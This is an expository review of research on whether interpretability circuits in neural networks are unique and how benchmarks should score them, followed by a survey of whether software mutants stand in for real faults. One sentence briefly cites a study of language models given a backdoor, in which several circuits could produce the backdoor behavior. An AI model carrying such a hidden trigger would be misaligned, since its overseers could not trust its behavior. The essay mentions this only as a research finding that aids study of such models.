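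Some of these explanations barely differ. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit usually leaves it perfect, so the 85 circuits are not 85 separate mechanisms. The difference between the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they describe different intermediate steps in the network's computation.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

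Passing every interchange test for the intended program doesn't prove that a network with an implanted circuit follows only that program. The strictness loss in SIIT removes part of the ambiguity by stopping components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, but a second algorithm could still fit the components inside. The implanted circuit is therefore a more reliable reference for where the computation happens than for what each step means.

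Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations in networks trained on several logic gates at once, up to about four. Implanting several circuits in each network might therefore make the reference less ambiguous as well as more realistic.

They point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It does matter for a benchmark, which has to mark answers as right or wrong.

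### Redundancy and OR gates

Redundancy is the simplest reason several circuits can work equally well. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues distinguish three ways a component can depend on its inputs. An AND gate works only if all its inputs are intact, while an OR gate works if at least one is. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so losing any of them weakens the result.

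Which inputs a method finds depends on whether it tests them by noising or denoising. Noising corrupts one activation in a run on the clean prompt, while denoising restores one clean activation in a run on the corrupted prompt.

| Gate | Corrupting one input (noising) | Restoring one input (denoising) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output lost | No change |
| OR | No change | Output restored |
| ADDER | Output weakened | Output partly restored |

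Most discovery methods, including ACDC and EAP, use noising, so they tend to miss inputs to OR gates. ACDC keeps only one input, as in Conmy and colleagues' example. EAP estimates each input's effect while the others are intact, so it tends to find none of them.

Suppose an implanted circuit computes B₁ = A₁ AND A₂, B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, and C = B₁ + B₂. It has six edges. The smallest circuit that preserves the output leaves out one input of the OR gate, so its recall is 5/6, or 83%, even though it is perfectly faithful and has no false positives. A method that misses both inputs has a recall of 67%. In general, a minimal faithful circuit contains only one of an OR gate's *n* inputs, so recall on that gate is 1/*n*, and a method that finds minimal circuits seems to do worse the more backups a network has.

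Chen, Zhu and colleagues modified three methods to use noising and denoising together and tested them on GPT-2 Small. Ablating the resulting circuits hurt task performance more than ablating circuits of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the new circuits left out fewer backup components. Faithfulness stayed about the same. Repeated runs also agreed more. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, two runs of ACDC differed on about 22 fewer edges on average, and two runs of Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges, differed on about 90 fewer. Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from arbitrary choices between interchangeable parts.

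A comparison with the hand-found IOI circuit supports this reading. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function in that circuit, while the inputs to an AND gate typically had different functions. The classification can still mislabel ADDER gates if the two searches return circuits of different sizes, and some gates, such as XOR, fit none of the three types.

### Different edges in language models

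The same ambiguity appears in larger models. Masiak and colleagues gave models a backdoor, and several circuits seemed able to produce the backdoor behavior, some inside the planted set and some partly outside it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such alternatives in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small, then searched again with a penalty on every edge they had already used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet each scored the correct name higher than the wrong one on every prompt. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged about 930 edges and had 11 in common.

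They conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, and that benchmarks with a single reference circuit rest on a false assumption. The warning about benchmarks is fair, but the evidence that the model normally uses many mechanisms is weaker. Their searches set everything outside the circuit to zero and used gradient descent to choose what to keep. Conmy and colleagues' results on a scrambled transformer show that such a search can partly create a behaviour the network no longer has. The test was also lenient, because a circuit passed if it scored the right name above one wrong name, which a random guess would do half the time.

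In the same study, stricter tests left fewer alternative circuits. When the researchers ran ACDC with resampling and changed only the order in which it visited the heads, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in all of them. Edge Pruning gave circuits of about 500 edges with 226 in common when it had to match the model's whole output distribution, but circuits averaging 320 edges with 35 in common when it only had to favour the right answer.

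Circuits with different edges may also be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. Three runs per model on each of these five word sets gave 75 circuits. Two circuits shared 37% to 79% of their combined edges, depending on the model, and circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands.

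If the edges found for only one band served a function specific to that band's words, they should help mainly with those words. When researchers added these edges to a core shared by all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own condition. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to reach at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Only 1% to 2% of the edges specific to one band appeared in all three runs.

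The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components in six of the transformers, and in those six the tests detected differences in both structure and function. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing. However, that result covers only connections between whole components, so the tests could have missed different computations inside a shared component.

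### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable it is to choose between several possible circuits by taking the most faithful one. They started from 14 reference circuits. Ten came from InterpBench and have between 72 and 587 edges. People found the other four in ordinary transformers, for IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation strings and acronyms.

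Each circuit had up to 180 variants, made by replacing some of its parts with the same number from elsewhere in the network. The smallest edits replaced one part and the largest replaced 75% of them. Because all the variants of a circuit are the same size and no discovery method was used to make them, any failure must come from the evaluation.

Each circuit got two scores. Faithfulness was the KL divergence from the whole network's output on 100 prompts, with the rest of the network resampled, mean-ablated or zero-ablated. Behaviour was the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the whole network on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. For Greater-Than, behaviour was instead the share of correct answers. A pair of circuits is misranked if one is more faithful but the other has the higher behaviour score.

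The table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked. The figures in brackets count only the pairs in which the preferred circuit's behaviour was at least 5 percentage points worse.

| Circuits | Ablation | Variant against reference | Variant against variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | Resampling | 2.8% (0%) | 3.1% (0.7%) |
| InterpBench | Mean | 4.7% (0.1%) | 6.0% (2.2%) |
| InterpBench | Zero | 30.5% (20.6%) | 33.2% (23.2%) |
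| Human-studied | Resampling | 4.9% (0%) | 5.7% (0.7%) |
| Human-studied | Mean | 16.5% (5.6%) | 15.5% (5.9%) |
| Human-studied | Zero | 25.1% (13.7%) | 32.1% (21.0%) |

Zero ablation is a very poor test of faithfulness, because circuits that hardly work can score higher than the implanted one. In one InterpBench network, the implanted circuit agrees with the whole network on 99.9% of answers. Variants with half of its edges replaced agree on 15% on average, and those with three quarters replaced agree on 11%. With zero ablation, 59 of these 60 variants scored as more faithful than the implanted circuit.

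This is partly a problem with the networks, since SIIT never trains them on zeroed activations. With resampling, no variant beat a reference circuit while behaving at least 5 points worse. The largest reversals are therefore strong evidence against using zero ablation on these networks, but little evidence about resampling.

Even with resampling, faithfulness sometimes misranked circuits that discovery methods had found. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the edge version of subnetwork probing 30 times per task and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. On the human-studied tasks, faithfulness misranked 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. These mistakes were usually small, with an average loss of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. On InterpBench, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 16%, with average losses of at most 0.34 points. Using the logit difference or a difference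 in probabilities instead of KL divergence did not solve the problem.

They blame what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs that the remaining components receive, so a circuit can score well because it works on unusual inputs, even if it isn't the one the network normally uses. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. They could correct the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those they only needed to restore about 5% of the places where ablated signals entered.

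This supports their explanation, but less strongly than the 96% suggests. They tried up to 50 random restorations for each pair and needed only one to work, although it also had to work on new prompts. Restoring activations moves both circuits closer to the whole network, so some rankings might flip for that reason alone. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily a correct ranking turns into a wrong one.

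### Is the behavioural criterion any better?

All these rates take the behavioural score as the standard, and that score uses resampling. When faithfulness with zero ablation disagrees with it, part of the disagreement comes from the difference between zero ablation and resampling. A researcher who trusted zero ablation more could use it as the standard instead and conclude that resampling misranks circuits. There is a good reason to prefer resampling on InterpBench, because it matches how the networks were made, but that reason doesn't apply to GPT-2.

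When both scores use resampling, the differences are often tiny. For the human-studied tasks, the median loss in comparisons with the reference was 0.33 percentage points. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, this loss is one answer in 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these rates, and many of the reversals could be due to chance.

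The behavioural score also does not identify the implanted circuit. On nine of the ten InterpBench networks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the whole network more often on average than the implanted circuit of the same size, and on the tenth both reached 100%. Since the networks' makers put the implanted circuit there, a higher score does not mean a better account of the mechanism. It is also too easy to score well, as one network's circuit still gave 90% of the right answers after the researchers replaced three quarters of its edges.

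Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without being its mechanism, so their results concern only behaviour. For InterpBench, they could have judged each variant by how many of the implanted edges it still has, a criterion that doesn't depend on ablation.

A method's score also depends on which edges the reference circuit includes. InterpBench specifies which components perform the task but not every connection between them. To make the reference circuits run correctly as sets of edges, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit. In the largest case, this expanded the list from 30 edges to 587. A method that reported exactly the 30 original edges would have a recall of 100% against the original list and 5% against the expanded one.

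Keeping all the outgoing edges when running a circuit can hide real differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two ways of running the same circuits and found that keeping all the edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Deciding whether two explanations are equivalent

A direct test of equivalence would compare what two circuits compute, not just their edges or answers. Sun and Toneva propose such a test for whole networks, in which two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they make variants by altering components outside a network's circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged.

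The test then checks whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks share a mechanism, the variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0. This score separated networks trained to sort from networks trained to count.

Sun and Toneva also applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task, where other researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Model size mattered little. For example, the test matched Pythia-160M with Pythia-2.8B.

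The test is awkward to use for scoring discovery methods because making the variants requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If the circuit is wrong, the alterations may change the mechanism. When a circuit has been implanted, the network's makers know which components lie outside it, so they could use the test to check whether two networks with different reference circuits need separate entries in a benchmark.

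Interchange interventions are more practical for comparing two circuits in the same network. If the circuits imply different results for a swap of activations, running the swap can show which is wrong. But working out those results requires an account of what each part does, and ACDC and EAP return only a list of edges.

### Scoring rules for alternatives

A benchmark can still separate many valid alternatives from errors using ablation alone. Its makers should first choose units and a type of ablation that match how they implanted the circuit. For InterpBench, that means scoring components and ablating by resampling. If they score edges anyway, they should not penalise a method for reporting an edge that the circuit needs but the reference list omits.

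*Missing parts* need two versions of recall. One counts every implanted edge. The other counts the inputs of an OR gate as a single item, which a method finds by reporting any of them. In the six-edge circuit above, the two versions give:

| What the method misses | Recall, every edge | Recall, OR inputs as one item |
|---|---|---|
| One input of the OR gate | 83% | 100% |
| One input of the AND gate | 83% | 80% |
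| Both inputs of the OR gate | 67% | 80% |

Ordinary recall penalises the first two mistakes equally, but only the second breaks the computation. The first circuit is still incomplete and would mislead someone who wanted to remove the behaviour, so the results should also include ordinary recall as the stricter figure.

*Extra parts* need a further test on the network. If swapping the activation of a reported part changes the answer while the rest of the network is intact, the reference is incomplete and the method was right to report the part. If the swap has no effect, the part may still be a backup, which researchers can check by disabling the implanted part it might replace. If the network then answers correctly until they disable the extra part as well, the extra part is a valid alternative. If the extra part has no effect in either situation, it is a false discovery. This procedure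 can miss some alternatives because parts can back each other up in larger groups.

The second step is unnecessary for 11 of the InterpBench networks. In these networks, swapping any single implanted component makes every answer wrong, which could not happen if another component compensated for it. A circuit that omits any implanted component is therefore wrong, even if it seems faithful.

A whole alternative circuit should have to do more than give the right answers. It should match the network's full output distribution on new prompts and do clearly better than the best circuit the same search can find in a scrambled copy of the network.

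Accepting alternatives also makes a benchmark easier to pass by luck. If 85 circuits count as correct, a random circuit is more likely to resemble one of them than to resemble a single reference, so the benchmark's makers have to recalculate the chance level. The usual procedure can't reveal several alternatives in one run because, as Rai and colleagues point out, it averages over all the prompts and returns one circuit. Repeating the search with different prompts or orders can reveal more of them. Edges that appear in most runs are the safest to report, and edges that replace one another from run to run are candidates for the OR-gate test.

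## How well do seeded faults stand in for real faults in software?

Software researchers have compared seeded faults with real ones since the 1990s. Test suites that detect more mutants (copies of a program with one small fault each) tend to detect more real faults, but estimates of the strength of this relationship differ widely. One reason is that seeded faults can resemble real ones in some ways but not others. For example, the two can be equally hard to detect on average even if different tests detect them.

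Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, credit Daran and Thévenod-Fosse (1996) with perhaps the first comparison of seeded and real faults. The 1996 study used a C program of about 1,000 lines with 12 real faults. Real faults also produced 85% of the incorrect internal states that seeded faults (mutants) produced in the running program. This result was encouraging, but it came from one small program and so gives only limited support for a general claim.

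### A program with 38 real faults

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche compared mutants with real faults and with faults planted by hand. The 38 real faults came from Space, a C program of about 6,000 lines from the European Space Agency. The program's developers had corrected most of them during testing and use. The hand-planted faults came from the Siemens suite, seven C programs of 137 to 513 lines that many researchers have used to evaluate testing methods.

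For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests from a large pool, and recorded the share of mutants and the share of other faults that each suite detected. In Space, the average suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. In the Siemens programs, the average detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points higher for mutants than for hand-planted faults.

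Either the Siemens mutants were unusually easy to detect or the planted faults were unusually hard. To find out which, Andrews and colleagues calculated the share of tests that detected each fault. On average, 14% of the tests for Space detected a given real fault, while 3.5% of the Siemens tests detected a given planted one. Better tests for Space can't explain the difference, because its mutants were harder to detect than those of most Siemens programs, so the planted faults must have been unusually hard to detect.

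The seeded faults in the Siemens suite were harder to detect because of how its makers selected them. They threw out about 38% of the faults they had planted because at least 350 tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. The result therefore shows that the difficulty of seeded faults depends on which ones researchers keep, not that people naturally plant harder faults than programmers make by accident. Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers could select hard mutants in the same way.

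Even in Space, the matching averages don't show that mutation scores are a reliable way to choose between test suites. Suppose one suite detects 80% of the mutants and 70% of the real faults, and another detects 70% of the mutants and 80% of the real faults. Both averages are 75%, but the suite with the higher mutation score detects fewer real faults.

Namin and Kakarla studied Space again in 2011 with a different mutation tool. According to Just and colleagues, they found only a weak correlation between the share of mutants and the share of real faults that a suite detected. The correlation was considerably stronger in five small Java classes, but graduate students had planted the faults in those classes. The two results on Space are compatible because Andrews and colleagues compared averages, whereas Namin and Kakarla compared individual suites. In the earlier experiment, all 5,000 suites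 for Space detected between 65% and 82% of the mutants but between 53% and 97% of the real faults, which is consistent with a weak correlation.

### Test suites that differ by one test

Just and colleagues (2014) studied far more real faults. They searched the version histories of five Java programs, totalling 321,000 lines of code, for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They found 1,179 candidates and kept 357 after removing those that would not compile, that no test could reproduce, or that they could not separate from unrelated changes. They then made about 230,000 mutants of the corrected programs, all in the classes that the fixes had changed.

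When developers fix a bug, they usually add or strengthen a test that would have caught it. Just and colleagues used these tests to build 480 pairs of test suites, with several pairs for faults that had several such tests. The suites in each pair differ by only one test, which lets the second suite detect a real fault that the first one misses. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the second suite should also detect mutants that the first one misses.

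| Lines of code the suite runs | Pairs | Pairs in which the mutation score rose | Newly detected mutants, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both suites | 258 | 59% | 2 |
| More in the second suite | 222 | 94% | 28 |

The first row is the fairer comparison, because a test that runs new code will probably detect some of the mutants in that code whether or not they have anything to do with the real fault. When the new test ran no new code, it detected no additional mutants in about 40% of pairs, even though it exposed a real fault.

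Of the 357 real faults, 262 (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant, meaning that a test that exposed the fault also detected a mutant that the older tests had missed. This criterion is lenient because one mutant was enough and each fault had over 600 on average. Mutation testing in practice works in the opposite direction. A developer writes a test to catch a surviving mutant and hopes that it will catch real faults too, but a test that detects a coupled mutant might still miss the fault.

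A second experiment came closer to this use. Just and colleagues automatically generated 35,141 test suites and looked at 194 faults that some of these suites detected and others missed. For 182 of the 194, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. The correlation between fault detection and mutation score was usually moderate or strong. In four of the five programs, it was significantly stronger than the correlation with the share of code that the tests ran.

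### Real faults that mutants miss

The other 95 faults had no coupled mutant. Just and colleagues inspected each one and judged that better mutation operators (the rules for changing the program text) could have covered 32 of them. In 12 cases, the tool would have had to delete a statement such as `return`, which mutation tools usually avoid because the result may not compile. In 11 others, a programmer had swapped two arguments of a function or left one out. One fault came from writing `-dim / 2` instead of `-0.5 * dim`. Java rounds the first expression to a whole number, so the two differ when `dim` is odd.

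For the remaining 63 faults, Just and colleagues saw no obvious operator that would help:

| Type of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 |
| Extra code that should not be there | 7 |
| Call to a similar but wrong function in the same program | 5 |
| Fault that depends on the surrounding code | 4 |
| Numerical problem, such as overflow | 4 |
| Breach of a rule that a library relies on | 3 |
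| One particular wrong constant | 3 |

(The 32 and the 63 are 9% and 18% of all the faults, which the paper gives as 10% and 17%.)

Most of these faults are missing from the mutants because no small change to correct code produces them. Replacing one operator doesn't turn a correct algorithm into a different, flawed one, and deleting a statement doesn't create an unnecessary special case. Stein and colleagues similarly found that the usual mutation operators often fail to reproduce real bugs because they cannot add new method calls or blocks of code.

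The faults that depend on surrounding code are subtler. In one, a function checked whether some data existed, but another part of the program read the data without the check. Mutants inside the function resemble this mistake, but other tests already detected all of them, so the test that exposed the real fault did not raise the mutation score.

Learning mutation operators from past bugs could cover some of the faults that traditional operators miss. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes a system at Facebook that does this semi-automatically and learns which kind of code each operator applies to. Because it learns from real bugs, its mutants don't have to be tiny changes. The paper also cites evidence that "wild-caught" mutants capture faults that the traditional operators cannot. Such a system still needs a recurring pattern to learn from, so it should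 help more with swapped arguments than with an algorithm whose error is unique to it.

### Controlling for the number of tests

Just and colleagues controlled for how much code the tests ran, but not for how many tests each suite contained. Papadakis and colleagues argued that differences in suite size had produced most of the correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. A larger suite detects more of both because it has more tests.

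Suppose half the test suites in a collection have 10 tests and half have 100. The small suites detect about 50% of the mutants, and each has a 20% chance of detecting a particular real fault. The large suites detect about 80% of the mutants, and each has a 60% chance of detecting the fault. Within each group, the small differences in mutation score are due to chance and unrelated to whether a suite detects the fault. Across the whole collection, mutation score and fault detection still have a correlation of about 0.4.

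Papadakis and colleagues tested this on 231 of the Java faults that Just and colleagues had collected and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random test suites of varying sizes, then 10,000 more at each of several fixed sizes. When suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, much as in the earlier study. When it was fixed, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. The results were similar in both languages.

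This is strong evidence that a raw correlation between the two scores overstates how informative mutants are about real faults. But the low correlations at fixed suite size may understate it. Suites of the same size from the same pool tend to have similar mutation scores. In the experiment on Space, for example, the middle 80% of suites scored between 72% and 78%. A correlation usually shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. The fixed-size figures are therefore more relevant to comparing similar suites than to comparing a poor suite with a thorough one.

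The same experiment also supports using mutants to improve a test suite. At each suite size, Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores against all suites. The top suites were significantly more likely to detect 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For these faults, the chance of detection was on average 11 percentage points higher in Java and 46 points higher in C.

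Fault detection can correlate only weakly with mutation score and still rise sharply at the highest scores, because the correlation describes the trend over the whole range. Several earlier studies had found that fault detection rises mainly once the mutation score is high. In that case, raising the score from 85% to 95% could improve fault detection much more than raising it from 40% to 50%.

### How many mutants behave like a real fault?

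Papadakis and colleagues also looked for the reason behind the weak correlations by comparing each mutant with the real fault in the same program. They used the Ochiai coefficient, which measures how often tests detect both:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{mutant}} \times n_{\text{fault}}}}$$

If the fault shows up 4 times, the mutant 9 times and both together 3 times, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. It is 1 if the two always show up together and 0 if they never do.

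For half of the faults, the most similar mutant had a similarity of at least 0.9, but only about 1% of mutants had a similarity above 0.5. A mutation score counts every mutant equally, so the few relevant ones barely affect it. If 10 of 1,000 mutants resemble a fault, a suite that detects all 10 scores only one percentage point higher than a suite that misses them.

The 1% is not as bad as it sounds, because mutants are supposed to represent the many faults a program could have, and most of them are in code unrelated to its actual fault. But location doesn't seem to fully explain the weak correlations. Papadakis and colleagues repeated the analysis for ten of the C faults, using only mutants on the faulty statements and on statements directly connected to them, and the correlations were still weak.

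Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, removed most of the effect of location by applying 31 mutation operators only to the lines that each fault's fix had changed. This produced 32,002 mutants for 144 of the Java faults. They then checked which of the developers' tests failed on each mutant, and whether those tests failed for the same reason as on the real fault.

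| Result of running the tests on a mutant | Share of mutants |
|---|---|
| Exactly the tests that expose the real fault fail, for the same reasons | 9.9% |
| The same, but other tests fail too | 9.0% |
| Only some of those tests fail, or they fail for other reasons | 30.7% |
| Only other tests fail | 11.4% |
| No test fails | 18.3% |
| The mutant does not compile | 20.6% |

Gay and Salahirad call the mutants in the first row strongly coupled. They found at least one for 74 of the 144 faults, or 51%. This is lower than the 73% in the earlier study mainly because strong coupling is a much stricter criterion. A strongly coupled mutant must behave exactly like the real fault on the developers' tests, whereas Just and colleagues only required that a test for the fault detect one extra mutant.

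The 9.9% also depends heavily on the choice of operators. A single operator, which replaces a function's return value, produced 58% of the mutants. It also varies by program. Under 1% of the mutants were strongly coupled in the Closure compiler, which has many internal checks that catch mutants for reasons unrelated to the original bug. Gay and Salahirad suggest keeping only the operators whose typical mutant comes reasonably close to the real fault, which would remove 81% of the mutants. They chose the operators using the same faults, so the benefit on new faults would probably be smaller.

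Companies that use mutation testing also discard most mutants. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that Google generated almost 17 million mutants for 760,000 code changes and showed developers about 2 million of them. The researchers consider most mutants unproductive. A test written to detect an unproductive mutant could even do harm by checking how the code works instead of what it should do, because such a test can fail when someone rewrites the code correctly.

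*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović et al., 2021) used data on almost 15 million mutants at Google to study how developers respond to mutants and whether mutation testing could have prevented serious real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) summarises the result as industrial confirmation that tests for mutants also detect real bugs. This evidence is valuable because it comes from working developers instead of randomly sampled test suites. But Google's system tries to show developers only useful mutants, so the evidence applies less to the unfiltered sets used in most experiments.

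### Rankings of testing techniques

Researchers often use mutants to decide which of several testing techniques is best. For this purpose, mutants don't have to be as hard to detect as real faults, as long as the techniques rank in the same order on both. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) checked whether they do in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*.

Test prioritisation means running the tests in an order that exposes faults as early as possible. The usual score for an ordering is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For a single fault, it is

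$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{p}{n} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

where *n* is the number of tests and *p* is the position of the first test that detects the fault. If the third of ten tests detects it, the score is 1 − 0.3 + 0.05, or 0.75.

Luo and colleagues ran eight prioritisation techniques on all 357 Java faults and on 100 random sets of mutants, each with as many mutants as there were real faults. The table gives the average APFD over the five programs.

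| How the technique chooses the next test | Real faults | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Differs most in topic from earlier tests | 0.700 | 0.832 |
| Differs most in wording from earlier tests | 0.696 | 0.834 |
| Differs most in the code it runs, among random candidates | 0.657 | 0.800 |
| Runs the most code | 0.610 | 0.757 |
| Genetic search for a good order | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| Can call the most functions not yet called | 0.597 | 0.818 |
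| Can call the most functions | 0.594 | 0.743 |
| Runs the most code not yet run | 0.583 | 0.897 |

Every technique scores better on mutants than on real faults, by about 0.18 on average. The ranking also changes, and the technique in the last row is the best on mutants but the worst on real faults. The rank correlation between the two columns (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones) is only 0.143. This means that the two columns put 16 of the 28 possible pairs of techniques in the same order, only slightly more than the 14 expected by chance.

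That one technique accounts for most of the disagreement. Without it, mutants and real faults agree on 16 of the remaining 21 pairs, and the correlation is 0.52. This is possibly because a technique that always looks for new code spreads its tests quickly over the whole program, which suits mutants scattered everywhere, whereas real faults may be concentrated in a few places. Luo and colleagues suggested there might be such a difference, but found no clear trend in the mutants' locations.

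The ranking on real faults is also uncertain, because the differences in APFD between pairs of techniques were not statistically significant. Even a perfect substitute for real faults might therefore have ranked the techniques differently. The results show that a clear win on mutants can disappear on real faults, but they don't show how often this happens to testing techniques in general.

The correlation varied considerably with the score and the program. When Luo and colleagues used a version of APFD that accounts for each test's running time, it was 0.571. For real faults coupled to mutants, the correlation by ordinary APFD was 0.71 in Closure but slightly negative in two other programs. Many bugs in Closure were mistakes in conditions, which mutation operators imitate well. Bugs in Commons Lang, one of the programs with a negative correlation, more often required fixes such as new error-handling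 code. Averaged over the five programs, the correlation was 0.29 for real faults coupled to mutants and zero for those that no operator could cover.

Making the mutants harder to detect did not fix the ranking. Luo and colleagues removed trivial mutants and redundant ones, which any test that detects some other mutant also detects. The scores were then about 3% too low instead of roughly 20% too high, but the rank correlation by APFD (average percentage of faults detected) was −0.071. Seeded faults can therefore be about as hard to detect as real ones and still produce the wrong ranking.

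Security researchers have the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports running eight fuzzers on 16 programs for a total of over 733,000 hours of processor time. The fuzzers typically found injected bugs faster than bugs that programmers had made by accident. The paper still concludes that injected bugs can reveal the strengths and weaknesses of different fuzzers.

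Some of their suggested improvements concern fuzzing tricks that work especially well on injected bugs. For example, an injected bug may be hidden behind a check for a particular long value. Some fuzzers split such a check into single-byte checks, which are much easier to pass one at a time, or take likely values from a dictionary. A fuzzer with these features could do well on the injected bugs without being equally good at finding others. The researchers therefore recommend injecting bugs that resist these tricks, putting them in more varied places and modelling them on organic bugs.

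### Mutants of neural networks

Deep-learning software adds a complication because training the same program twice gives two slightly different networks. Researchers can seed a fault before training by changing the data or the training program, for instance by mislabelling some examples or lowering the learning rate. They can also damage the trained network, for instance by adding noise to its weights or blocking a neuron. This takes much less compute because it requires no retraining.

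Ahmed and colleagues compared both kinds of mutant with 86 real faults from four public collections. Nineteen of the faults were in training data and the rest were in training programs. The pre-training mutants came from a tool with 24 operators derived from real deep-learning faults. The post-training mutants came from a tool with 17 operators, of which the researchers used eight. The other nine work only on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and the study included no such networks. The researchers trained five copies of each correct network, each faulty network and each pre-training mutant. For every test input *t*, they calculated the share of copies that got the answer wrong when the corresponding correct network got it right.

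Writing $p_m(t)$ for this share in the mutant and $p_f(t)$ in the network with the real fault, the two measures of realism are

$$\text{coupling strength} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_m(t),\, p_f(t))}{\sum_t p_m(t)} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_m(t),\, p_f(t))}{\sum_t \max(p_m(t),\, p_f(t))}$$

Suppose the shares of copies that fail on three inputs are 1, 0.4 and 0 with the mutant, and 1 on every input with the real fault. The coupling strength is 1.4/1.4, or 1, because every input that exposes the mutant exposes the real fault at least as reliably. The overlap is only 1.4/3, or about 0.47, because the real fault causes many more failures.

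Pre-training mutants were significantly more realistic than post-training mutants on both measures. Most pre-training operators had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, while the best post-training operator reached about 0.5. However, one of two sets of post-training mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 30 of the 86 faults.

Even the better mutants overlapped little with the real faults. The median overlap was about 0.15 to 0.25 for the pre-training operators and below 0.2 for the post-training ones. Any two damaged networks would probably overlap somewhat, because inputs that a network only just classifies correctly are easy to disturb. The comparison between the two kinds of mutant is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

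Ahmed and colleagues suggest that pre-training mutants do better because they imitate mistakes that developers actually make and because the fault can affect the whole training process. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because the tools differ in both respects, and the pre-training tool also discards mutants that are trivial or that it can't distinguish from the correct network.

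### Why the studies disagree

Many of the conflicting results come from studies that asked different questions. Andrews and colleagues asked whether mutants and real faults are equally easy to detect. Just and colleagues asked whether a test that detects a real fault also detects some new mutant. Luo and colleagues asked whether both kinds of fault rank techniques in the same order. A set of mutants can match real faults on any one of these criteria without matching them on the others.

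The dispute about test-suite size is more substantial, because Just and colleagues and Papadakis and colleagues measured nearly the same thing on many of the same faults. Newer evidence suggests that the answer depends on where the test suites come from. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) asked 11 language models to write tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a bug. They ran some models in two modes and gave each the correct and the faulty version of every method, which produced 8,268 suites with over 100,000 tests in total.

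Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that the number of tests explained the relationship between mutation score and the detection of real bugs. When the language models had seen the correct code, mutation scores helped show which model's tests were better, even among suites of the same size. One plausible reason this differs from the result of Papadakis and colleagues is that they drew random suites from a single pool, so the suites differed mainly in how many tests they had. Suites from different language models also differ in test quality, which a mutation score can reflect.

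Mutation scores did not help when the models had seen the faulty code. Mutation testing requires the original program to pass every test before it is mutated. Here the original program contains the bug, so this requirement would remove the tests that expose it.

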